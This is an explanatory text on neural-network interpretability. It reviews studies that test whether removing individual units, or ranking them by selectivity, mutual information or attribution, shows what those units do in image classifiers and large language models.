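Even a double dissociation doesn't reveal what a part does. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) applied the methods of neuroscience to a simulation of an early Atari game console's processor, which engineers understand completely. They removed its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether the processor could still start each of three games: Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

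Removing any one of 1,565 transistors had no effect, and removing any one of 1,560 others stopped all three games. Some of the remaining few hundred stopped only one game when removed. By the logic of lesion studies, a transistor whose removal stops only Donkey Kong would be a Donkey Kong transistor, and a second one whose removal stops only Space Invaders would complete a double dissociation.

Jonas and Kording call this conclusion "grossly misleading". Each transistor belongs to a simple circuit, such as one that adds two binary digits, and is not specific to any game. Suppose Donkey Kong is the only one of the three games that needs a certain kind of subtraction to draw its opening screen. A transistor in the subtraction circuit would then look specific to Donkey Kong until someone tested a fourth game that needs the same subtraction.

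Jonas and Kording suggest that the lesions would have been more informative if the processor had repeated a single operation, so that each behaviour depended on one function. The sentences in the number experiments come closer to this than video games do, because "The boys near the car" and "The boy near the car" differ only in the number of the subject. The analysis of gates and weights helps even more, since it explains how the units produce the behaviour, which the processor lesions alone did not.

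A unit can also enable an ability without carrying any information for it, like the earlier unit that always outputs 3. If only the sentiment signal depended on that constant, setting the unit to zero would destroy the network's ability to detect sentiment and leave every other ability intact, so the damage would be perfectly specific.

### Four neurons that everything needs

Some neurons in large models resemble the 1,560 transistors whose removal stops every game. Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026), in *Sparse Neuron Ablation Triggers Catastrophic Collapse of the Language Core*, studied two models with 7 billion parameters that describe images in words. Silencing four output neurons in the feed-forward layers of one model, LLaVA-1.5, stopped it from producing any meaningful text. For pictures of dogs, perplexity rose from 2.2 to about 14,400. Silencing the same four neurons had this effect for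 all ten kinds of object tested, and the model also failed on prompts without an image. Silencing four random neurons had almost no effect.

The other model, InstructBLIP, withstood much more damage, collapsing only after it lost between 1,000 and 14,400 neurons, depending on the object. In both models, damage to the parts that process images had a different effect. LLaVA's descriptions stopped matching the pictures only after it lost 17–30% of the neurons in its image encoder, and even then they remained fluent.

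The comparison with random neurons shows that the four are special, but they are no more specific to dogs than to cups or trains. If removing them stops the model from recognising a dog, that does not show that they hold the concept of a dog.

The four neurons may hold no information about the input. Lu and colleagues ranked LLaVA's neurons only by the size of their activations. Two of the four are near the start of the language model and two are near its end. That language model descends from LLaMA2-7B, in which Sun and colleagues found a few enormous activations at two fixed positions. The four neurons may create such activations and later cancel them. If so, replacing their outputs with the right averages should do little harm, as it did in LLaMA2-7B.

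### Specificity in six large models

*Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (Han, Andreas and colleagues, 2026) tested whether removing the neurons for one ability spares the others, using 46 tasks and six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters. Eight tasks tested language, 20 formal reasoning (such as arithmetic and computer code), nine physical reasoning and nine social reasoning. Each problem had an alternative version with a different answer, such as 86 + 16 for 86 + 15.

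They chose neurons by attribution patching, the same kind of gradient-based estimate that Mishra used:

score = (activation on the original − activation on the alternative) × gradient

The gradient is the rate at which the model's preference for the right answer changes as the neuron's activation changes. Attribution is a different criterion from mutual information. In the toy film-review network where B is an idle copy of A, suppose both have an activation of 2 for a favourable review and 0 for its unfavourable version. They carry the same information about sentiment, but A has a weight of 1 and gets an attribution score of 2 × 1 = 2, while B has a weight of 0 and gets 2 × 0 = 0. Attribution already includes an estimate of the effect of removal, so these experiments can't show that units with high mutual information would be equally important.

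For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of the neurons with positive scores, between 1,311 and 2,523 neurons depending on the model. They then ran the model on a different task and replaced those neurons' activations with the ones from the alternative version of each problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy in percentage points.

| Neurons chosen for | Loss on other tasks in the same domain | Loss on tasks in other domains |
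|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 | 0.46 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

Language and formal reasoning show a clear double dissociation. When the researchers inspected text from models without their language neurons, they found grammatical errors but mostly sound reasoning. Models without their neurons for physical reasoning wrote well-formed sentences but reached wrong conclusions. The result for social reasoning is less certain because the difference between domains was not statistically significant.

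The size of the losses depends heavily on the replacement value. Activations from the alternative problem push the model towards a wrong answer, so they do more than remove information. For Qwen2.5-32B, Han and colleagues also tried zero and the average. These are the results for its language neurons:

| Replacement | Loss on other language tasks | Loss on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Value from the alternative problem | 19.6 | 0.4 |
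| Zero | 8.5 | 0.7 |
| Average | 6.2 | 0.6 |

With the usual replacements, the damage to language tasks was less than half as large, but still at least ten times the damage elsewhere. The specificity therefore depends less on the choice of replacement than the headline figure of 20.4 points does.

The damage also depended on how many neurons the researchers removed. In the same model, with all domains combined, removing the top 0.05% lowered scores by 15.0 points within the domain and 1.2 outside it. Removing the top 5% lowered them by 43.0 and 16.6 points. Neurons further down the ranking were more widely shared, so removing more neurons did less specific damage.

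Five of the eight language tasks test agreement, such as "this hat" and "these hats" or "the actress stands" and "the actresses stand". Kryvosheieva and colleagues found that models use overlapping units for different kinds of agreement in English, Russian and Chinese. Across 57 languages, the more similar two languages were in structure, the more units they shared for subject-verb agreement. Much of the overlap among the language tasks may therefore come from agreement rather than from language in general.

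Tasks within a domain can also share vocabulary and format, as do seven of the nine physical tasks, which use the same prompt template. To test whether shared vocabulary could produce the pattern, Han and colleagues repeated the analysis on GPT-2, which can't solve the reasoning tasks. Its neurons separated language from everything else but didn't separate the three kinds of reasoning. Neuron overlap also followed the domains after they accounted for how similar the prompts were in meaning. Vocabulary is therefore unlikely to explain the whole pattern, although GPT-2 differs from the larger models in many ways besides its ability to reason.

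### Necessary, specific and still not unique

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) measured specificity directly. They studied *circuits*, the parts of a model that produce a particular behaviour, in five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. They used six tasks, including addition, Boolean logic and school science questions.

For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they used attribution to find the 10% of neurons that contributed most. The task's circuit consisted of the neurons that made this list for at least half of the examples. They removed the circuit and measured accuracy on new examples. They also removed a random set of the same size for comparison, and defined

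necessity = (accuracy without the random set − accuracy without the circuit) / intact accuracy

If a model scores 90% intact, 80% without the random set and 35% without the circuit, the necessity is 45/90, or 0.5.

For specificity, let D(A, B) be the accuracy lost on task A when the researcher removes the circuit for task B. Then

specificity gap = D(A, A) − average of D(A, B) over the other tasks B

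If removing the addition circuit lowers the addition score by 60 points and removing one of the other circuits lowers it by 20 on average, the gap is 40 points. A circuit that every task depends on can have high necessity and a gap of zero. LLaVA's four neurons are an extreme case, because the ranking selected the same four for every kind of object.

Li and Subramani repeated the analysis with much larger parts, namely whole attention heads and feed-forward blocks. They tried both zero and the average as replacement values.

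| | Heads and blocks | Single neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Share of an example's list that is in the task's circuit (median) | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Necessity, zero | 0.56 | 0.49 |
| Necessity, average | 0.59 | 0.49 |
| Specificity gap, zero | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, average | 1.6 points | 36.1 points |

Both kinds of circuit pass the test of necessity. But removing the heads and blocks chosen for addition harmed addition barely more than removing those chosen for an unrelated task. In one Llama model, 17 parts belonged to the circuits of all six tasks, and 14 of them were feed-forward blocks. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so it probably includes some that any given task needs.

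The neuron circuits were specific, but the first row shows that they were incomplete. A neuron important for one addition problem was usually not important for most others. The circuit left out about 96% of the neurons on a typical example's list, so it describes only the small part of how the model does the task that is shared across problems.

That common part can miss the ability altogether. In one task, the model must end a sentence with the right name, as in the example about Mary and John and the apple. Removing the neuron circuit for this task left accuracy unchanged. Li and Subramani studied this in a Gemma model, using features learned by a separate network instead of neurons. Removing the 256 features that most examples shared did not affect accuracy, but removing each example's own top features made the right name far less likely. They conclude that the shared features encode the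 sentence template, while those that select the name differ from sentence to sentence.

They also chose neurons with a second attribution method, which handles gradients differently. Its circuits performed about as well, with a necessity of 0.50 and a specificity gap of 26.8 points when the replacement value was zero. But the two methods mostly picked different neurons. Of all the neurons in the two circuits for a given task and model, an average of only 16% were in both. Two largely different sets of neurons can therefore both be necessary for a task and specific to it, so these tests don't show that either set is the only place where the ability resides.

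## Whether a selectivity score predicts the effect of removal

Lakretz and colleagues found the number units by removing every unit in turn, and attribution scores estimate the effect of removal. Mutual information and selectivity scores don't measure or estimate that effect. A researcher who ranks units by either score and removes the top few assumes that the units that respond most clearly to a factor are also the ones the network relies on. In 2018, Morcos and colleagues tested this assumption on image classifiers and found that it did not hold. Other researchers replied that Morcos and colleagues had measured the wrong kind of damage, or had compared units from layers that shouldn't be compared.

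### The 2018 result

Morcos and colleagues used a fully connected network for MNIST (handwritten digits), an 11-layer convolutional network for CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs in ten classes), and a 50-layer network for ImageNet (1,000 classes). They calculated each unit's class selectivity index on the test images, then set the unit to zero and measured how much the network's loss rose. Loss is a penalty that grows as the network gives the right class a lower probability.

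On MNIST, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095, although the two would rise together if the network relied most on selective units. On CIFAR-10 the correlation was −0.428, so removing the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. On ImageNet, removing selective feature maps was no more harmful than removing unselective ones.

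Mutual information, used in place of the index, was also a poor predictor of the effect of removal overall, though there were hints of a relationship in the very early and very late layers of the CIFAR-10 network.

Earlier research on shrinking networks had found that removing a feature map tends to do more harm when its weights are large. Selectivity was unrelated to weight size in the ImageNet network and negatively related to it in the CIFAR-10 network.

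Morcos and colleagues concluded that highly selective units might even harm a network, and that explaining networks through such units "may be misleading". They suspected this partly because, among 200 networks they trained on CIFAR-10, those that did best on new photographs were also less sensitive to losing units. But they cautioned that they had tested selectivity only for whole classes, not for features such as edges or textures.

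### Damage to one class at a time

A unit that helps with only one class can't have much effect on average accuracy. If a network has C equally common classes, then

overall drop = (1/C) × sum of the drops in each class

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, therefore measured the damage to each class separately. One of their networks, a version of AlexNet, sorted photographs into 365 kinds of scene. A unit in its last convolutional layer responded to beds. Removing this unit lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6% to 50.4%, but accuracy fell by 23 percentage points for youth hostels and by 15 for bedrooms. Averaged over all 365 classes, those two drops lower overall accuracy by about 0.1 points, roughly half of the total drop.

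Removing other units had similar effects. Removing one that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half of the units in that layer, removal lowered accuracy on at least one class by over 10 points.

Looking for the worst-hit of 365 classes will turn up some large drops in accuracy by chance, especially with only 200 test images per class. As a control, Zhou and colleagues replaced the units with the same number of random mixtures of them and removed one mixture at a time. The worst-hit class generally lost less accuracy than when they removed a real unit.

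The results for selectivity help explain the negative correlation on CIFAR-10. Removing a more selective unit lowered overall accuracy less but lowered accuracy for the worst-hit class more. Suppose a network has 100 classes of equal size. Removing a selective unit lowers accuracy by 40 points on one class, and removing an unselective unit lowers it by 2 points on every class. Overall accuracy falls by 0.4 points in the first case and 2 points in the second, so the unselective unit looks five times as important, although no class depends on it heavily.

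A unit's selectivity also gave some indication of which class would lose the most accuracy when the unit was removed. Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier on units from three networks to predict that class from a unit's selectivity for every class. On units from two other networks, it was right 38% of the time, far better than guessing among 365 classes.

They also removed several units together, at each step adding the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered accuracy on that class by 28% on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40%. Removing random units had a negligible effect. A later study, *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), found the same pattern in a layer of 512 units. The network could tell ski resorts from other scenes with 81.4% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%.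 Removing the four units most important for ski resorts lowered this to 64.0%, and removing the top 20 lowered it to 53.5%. Accuracy over all the classes fell only from 53.3% to 52.6%.

These group results show that a class can depend on a few units, but not that a selectivity score would find those units, because the researchers chose them by how much damage their removal caused. In the 2020 study, units that mattered to only one class, or to none, matched human concepts less well than units that mattered to more than one. This makes sense if the clearest units detect objects that appear in many scenes. A snow detector, for example, would help with ski resorts, glaciers and igloos.

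Averaging over classes also can't fully explain the 2018 result. It can hide a large loss in one class when a dataset has 365 or 1,000 classes, but the two correlations that Morcos and colleagues reported come from datasets with ten. With ten classes, a 23-point loss in one would lower overall accuracy by 2.3 points, which would be easy to detect.

### Ranking units within a layer

Amjad and colleagues looked for the explanation in the differences between layers. Their fully connected networks had two hidden layers of 100 units for digits and clothing, and four hidden layers of 250 or 500 units for CIFAR-10. They averaged their results over 35 or 50 networks with different random initial weights so that the results would not depend on one unusual network.

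The researchers scored every unit by its mutual information with the class. Removing a single unit often made no visible difference, so they removed units cumulatively, starting with the lowest scores. If mutual information predicts damage, this order should do less harm than removing units at random.

When all the units of an MNIST network were ranked together, removing low-scoring units did more harm than removing random ones. The difference was small in networks trained with a penalty on large weights but severe in those trained with dropout. This agreed with the 2018 finding. When the units of each layer were ranked separately, however, removing low-scoring units generally did less harm than removing random ones.

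This is an example of *Simpson's paradox*, in which a relationship that holds within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. The invented network below has two layers of three units each.

| Unit | Layer | Mutual information | Accuracy lost on removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.05 bits | 4 points |
| Q | 1 | 0.10 bits | 5 points |
| R | 1 | 0.15 bits | 6 points |
| S | 2 | 0.50 bits | 1 point |
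| T | 2 | 0.60 bits | 2 points |
| U | 2 | 0.70 bits | 3 points |

Within each layer, removing a higher-scoring unit always does more damage, so the rank correlation between score and damage is 1. Across all six units it is −0.54, because every unit in layer 2 scores higher than any in layer 1 but does less damage when removed. A researcher who removed the three lowest-scoring units would remove all of layer 1 and leave layer 2 with no input.

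Selectivity scores for single units tend to rise with depth, while the damage from removing them tends to fall, because later layers are often more redundant and the general features in the first layer feed everything that follows. In the MNIST networks trained with dropout, most first-layer units had less mutual information than any second-layer unit. Removing the units with the least mutual information first therefore meant removing almost only first-layer units at the start, and accuracy collapsed as the number removed approached 100.

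Ranking within layers worked particularly well in one layer of the CIFAR-10 networks. About 70 of the 250 units in the third hidden layer had scores above zero. Removing those 70 left the network unable to classify anything, while removing the other 180 had a negligible effect. But this was an easy test, because most of the 180 were probably inactive, and setting an inactive unit to zero changes nothing.

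In the fourth layer, the 100 highest-scoring units were enough for full accuracy, but Amjad and colleagues had to remove about 250 units before the network could no longer classify. Many of those 250 units could therefore replace one another, so a high score did not mean that the network needed that particular unit.

### Where ranking within layers fails

The relationship was weak in networks with sigmoid units, whose activations all lie between 0 and 1. It was also unclear in networks trained with batch normalisation. Random removals harmed those networks less, and removing units by rank made little difference. Amjad and colleagues suggest that batch normalisation combined with dropout may add redundancy in the deeper layers.

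Some layers were exceptions, even in networks that otherwise fitted the rule. In the second layer of the MNIST networks, removing units in ranked order had almost the same effect as removing them at random, probably because many units held the same information. The result was similar in the first layer of the CIFAR-10 networks, but seemingly for the opposite reason. Units in that layer varied a great deal but had little mutual information with the class, which suggests that they were informative mainly in combination.

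Amjad and colleagues use Simpson's paradox to reconcile their results with the 2018 study by Morcos and colleagues. The paradox explains the results from their own networks well, but it can't fully explain the earlier results. Morcos and colleagues also calculated the correlation for each layer of the CIFAR-10 network. Most of the negative relationship came from within the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. The convolutional networks that Morcos and colleagues studied normally used batch normalisation, one of the conditions in which ranking within layers also failed for Amjad and colleagues.

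In a more recent study, *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), Ranadive, Thakurdesai, Morcos and colleagues tested a 50-layer network on ImageNet. They removed units from one module at a time, each module being a stack of several layers. Removing the most selective units first did less damage than removing random ones in the first three modules, but more in the last. Because each module contains several layers, differences between those layers could still have affected the results.

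One reason for the difference may be that class is the wrong factor to look for in an early layer, where units mostly detect simple patterns that many classes share. Amjad and colleagues cite work by Ukita on selectivity for edge orientation instead of class. In the early layers, removing filters that were highly selective for orientation harmed accuracy more than removing unselective ones. In the deeper layers, removing filters had little overall effect.

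### Training for more or less selectivity

Removing a unit shows what one trained network loses without it. It can't show whether a network has to develop selective units to work well, because the other units learned their weights while that unit was present. Leavitt and Morcos, in *Selectivity considered harmful*, therefore changed the selectivity of whole networks during training. They added a term to the loss that training minimises:

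loss = classification loss − α × average selectivity index

A negative α penalises selectivity and a positive α rewards it. The researchers averaged the selectivity index within each layer, then across layers, so that layers with many units did not dominate. They left out the output layer because its units have to be selective. They trained 20 networks for each setting.

These are the results of penalising selectivity in an 18-layer network trained on Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet:

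| α | Average selectivity index | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.35 | 51.6% |
| −1 | 0.22 | 53.6% |
| −3 | 0.12 | about the same as with α = 0 |

Moderately reducing selectivity improved the network, and cutting it to a third did not harm it. In a network trained on CIFAR-10, Leavitt and Morcos reduced the selectivity index by a factor of about 20, and accuracy fell by only about 2 points. Rewarding selectivity reduced accuracy even at the smallest value of α they tried. At α = 5, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet fell to about 25%.

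Silent units can't fully explain the harm, because even in networks that already performed worse, most units were active for at least 80% of images.

The penalty might also shift selectivity from single units to weighted combinations of them. Leavitt and Morcos tested this by searching each layer for the combination with the highest selectivity. That combination's index also fell as the penalty increased, except in the last two convolutional layers, where it hardly changed. So outside those two layers, selectivity had not simply shifted from units to combinations.

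This is strong evidence that these classifiers don't need highly selective units, but weaker evidence about mutual information, because a unit with a low selectivity index can still carry plenty of information.

The timing of the penalty also matters. Ranadive and colleagues found that selectivity rises sharply in the first pass through the training images, then falls over the next few passes in all but the last module. Applying a strong penalty to those earlier modules from the beginning lowered accuracy throughout training, but when they waited until after the first pass, the network did about as well as one without a penalty. Rewarding selectivity during the early passes did not help.

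One suggested explanation is that the selective units in the early and middle layers of a finished network are left over from early training, when later layers may have used them as a shortcut. Removing selective units from those layers did more damage early in training than at the end, but even then, removing random units did more. If this explanation is right, a unit can be selective because it once helped the network learn, even though the finished network hardly uses it.

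### Units that a probe can read

A probe combines information from many units, so it might locate what a network relies on better than a score for single units. Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022), in *Much Easier Said Than Done*, compared what probes could read with what ablation damaged in four image classifiers trained on ImageNet. They divided the units of each layer into 16 equal groups based on how much more active a unit was for a chosen class than for other classes and how active it was on average.

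They trained a linear probe on each group, then set the group to zero and measured how many places the correct class fell in the network's ranking of the 1,000 classes. They did this for 50 classes in AlexNet and eight classes in each of the other three networks.

The probes did best on units that were either much more or much less active for the chosen class than for others. But removing the units that were less active for a class had no effect on the network's recognition of that class. Removing the group that was both the most selective for the class and the most active did the most damage. In one layer of AlexNet, this moved the correct answer for pictures of bookcases down nearly 300 places in the network's ranking.

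Hayne and colleagues measured the damage from removing a unit only on pictures of the class itself, which probably explains part of the mismatch. A unit that responds to everything except bookcases is nearly inactive when the picture shows a bookcase, so setting it to zero then changes very little, even though a probe can use that inactivity as evidence of a bookcase. Removing the unit might make the network classify other pictures as bookcases, but their measurement would not include those errors.

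Removing a more active unit is also a larger intervention. If the weights are equal, setting an activation of 10 to zero changes the next layer's input ten times as much as setting an activation of 1 to zero. Removing the most active units may therefore do more damage partly because the change is larger. Hayne and colleagues didn't test mutual information. In two of the four networks, other groups of units also mattered.

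### Language neurons in 17 models

How researchers rank neurons can also change what they conclude from removing them. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?*, Wu, Zhao and Chen (2026) looked for neurons specific to Chinese or English in 17 language models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters. They used 44 pairs of sentences with the same meaning, 32 to choose the neurons and 12 to measure the damage from removing them.

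In one experiment, researchers ranked neurons by activation × gradient, an attribution score. They then set the top neurons for one language to zero and compared how much the error rose on each of the two languages. In one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, removing the Chinese neurons raised the error by 10.7 nats per token on a Chinese sentence and by only 0.5 on an English one.

For nine of the models, the researchers also ranked neurons by the difference in activation between the languages, a measure of selectivity. The table shows how many models lost significantly more performance in the language whose neurons they had removed.

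| Ranking | Models tested | Chinese | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation × gradient | 17 | 17 | 5 |
| Difference in activation | 9 | 7 | 7 |

The first ranking would lead a researcher to conclude that these models have Chinese neurons but usually no separate English ones, while the second gives similar results for both languages. The result for Chinese changed in two of the nine models. The result for English must have changed in at least two, since only five models had passed for English under the first ranking.

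The counts may overstate the disagreement, because with 12 test sentences a real difference can easily miss significance. Wu and colleagues therefore added the two differences for each model under the first ranking. The total was significantly positive in all 17 models, so removing a language's neurons tended to hurt that language more than the other. But in the largest Llama model, removing the English neurons hurt Chinese more than English, and the total was positive only because the effect of removing the Chinese neurons was so specific to Chinese.

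Whether a neuron looks specific to one language also depends on which languages the researchers compare. *Distribution-aware Language Neuron Identification in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2026) studied seven languages and allowed a neuron to belong to several of them. It found that 57.6% of the neurons for Chinese formed a cluster shared with Japanese. In a test with only Chinese and English sentences, these neurons would look specific to Chinese.

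Wu and colleagues also show how choosing the best neurons inflates those neurons' scores. They looked for single neurons that respond to a concept, such as Paris, and measured the gap between each neuron's activations with and without the concept. In one model the gap was about six standard deviations on the examples used to choose the neurons, but only about two on new examples. Forcing one of these neurons to a fixed value made the model's text worse without making it write about the concept.

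### Correcting the neurons that respond to noise

Another way to test selective neurons is to repair them instead of removing them. Singh and Krishna (2026), in *Interpreting Speckle Effects Through Neuron Interventions*, tried this on SARMAE, a model trained to fill in the hidden parts of radar images. Radar images contain *speckle*, a grainy noise that appears when echoes from many small reflectors interfere with each other. Singh and Krishna created artificial scenes of edges, stripes and blocks, so that they knew what the model should reconstruct, and then added speckle.

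They found 36 neurons that responded selectively to speckle even when most of the image was hidden. These neurons mainly followed the lopsided mix of brightness values that speckle produces. If they caused the model's errors, giving them the activations they have for the clean image should improve the reconstruction. Singh and Krishna measured this as

recovery = (r restored − r noisy) / (r clean − r noisy)

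where r is the correlation between the model's reconstruction and the true scene. If r were 0.8 for clean images, 0.5 for noisy ones and 0.62 after the repair, the recovery would be 40%.

Restoring the 36 selective neurons made the reconstruction slightly worse (a recovery of −2.5%). Restoring 64 other neurons, which Singh and Krishna had chosen by attribution, gave a recovery of 44.1%. When they restored those 64 but kept the selective neurons at their noisy values, 96.5% of the improvement remained.

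The comparison is not quite fair, because all 64 neurons were in the first feed-forward layer, where repairs worked best, while 33 of the 36 selective neurons were in later layers. But Singh and Krishna also compared equal numbers of neurons within the deeper layers. Those chosen by attribution recovered 18.8% and those chosen by selectivity recovered −3.1%, so the difference between layers can't explain the whole result.

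A better explanation is that the selective neurons carry information about the noise, while the task requires information about the scene. When Singh and Krishna replaced the 64 neurons' activations with clean ones from a different scene, keeping the size of the change the same, recovery was −20.2%. The neurons helped only when their activations matched the scene the model was reconstructing.

Attribution had an advantage in this comparison because it used the gradient of the same reconstruction score that the researchers then tried to improve. It lost that advantage when Singh and Krishna used the model to recognise types of land cover. Restoring the whole first feed-forward layer improved average precision by 4.28 points, but restoring only the 64 neurons changed it by −0.19 points, which is consistent with no effect.

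The experiment tests whether errors in certain neurons cause errors in the output, not whether the model needs those neurons. Singh and Krishna tested both for the 64 neurons. Replacing these neurons' activations with averages on clean images lowered r by 0.042, while doing the same to comparable groups of neurons lowered it by at most 0.002.

### Matching the score, the outcome and the layer

The evidence supports a narrower prediction than the one Morcos and colleagues tested. Within a layer, removing units with higher scores for a factor tends to do more damage to performance on that factor. A score for one factor doesn't predict damage to overall accuracy or to another task, and scores from different layers are not comparable. Even when the units are in the same layer and the test measures performance on the scored factor, redundancy or batch normalisation can hide the relationship.

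Ait Hou and Hwa's experiments on words with two meanings come close to a matched test because they measured the damage to each meaning separately. One test examined one word at a time in a single layer of GPT-2. For "match", removing units that responded to the word in either sense damaged both meanings equally, while removing the units selective for one meaning was 5.5 times as specific to that meaning. For "light", removing the selective units was 12 times as specific.

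The large models that Han and colleagues studied also fit this pattern, although the researchers chose neurons by attribution rather than selectivity. Removing neurons chosen on one language task mainly impaired performance on other language tasks, and the pattern of impairment across tasks was similar in all six models.

Matching is more useful for predicting which ability removal will impair than for predicting how much. In models with thousands of units, Ait Hou and Hwa removed about 50 that distinguished word meanings, and the output probabilities barely changed.
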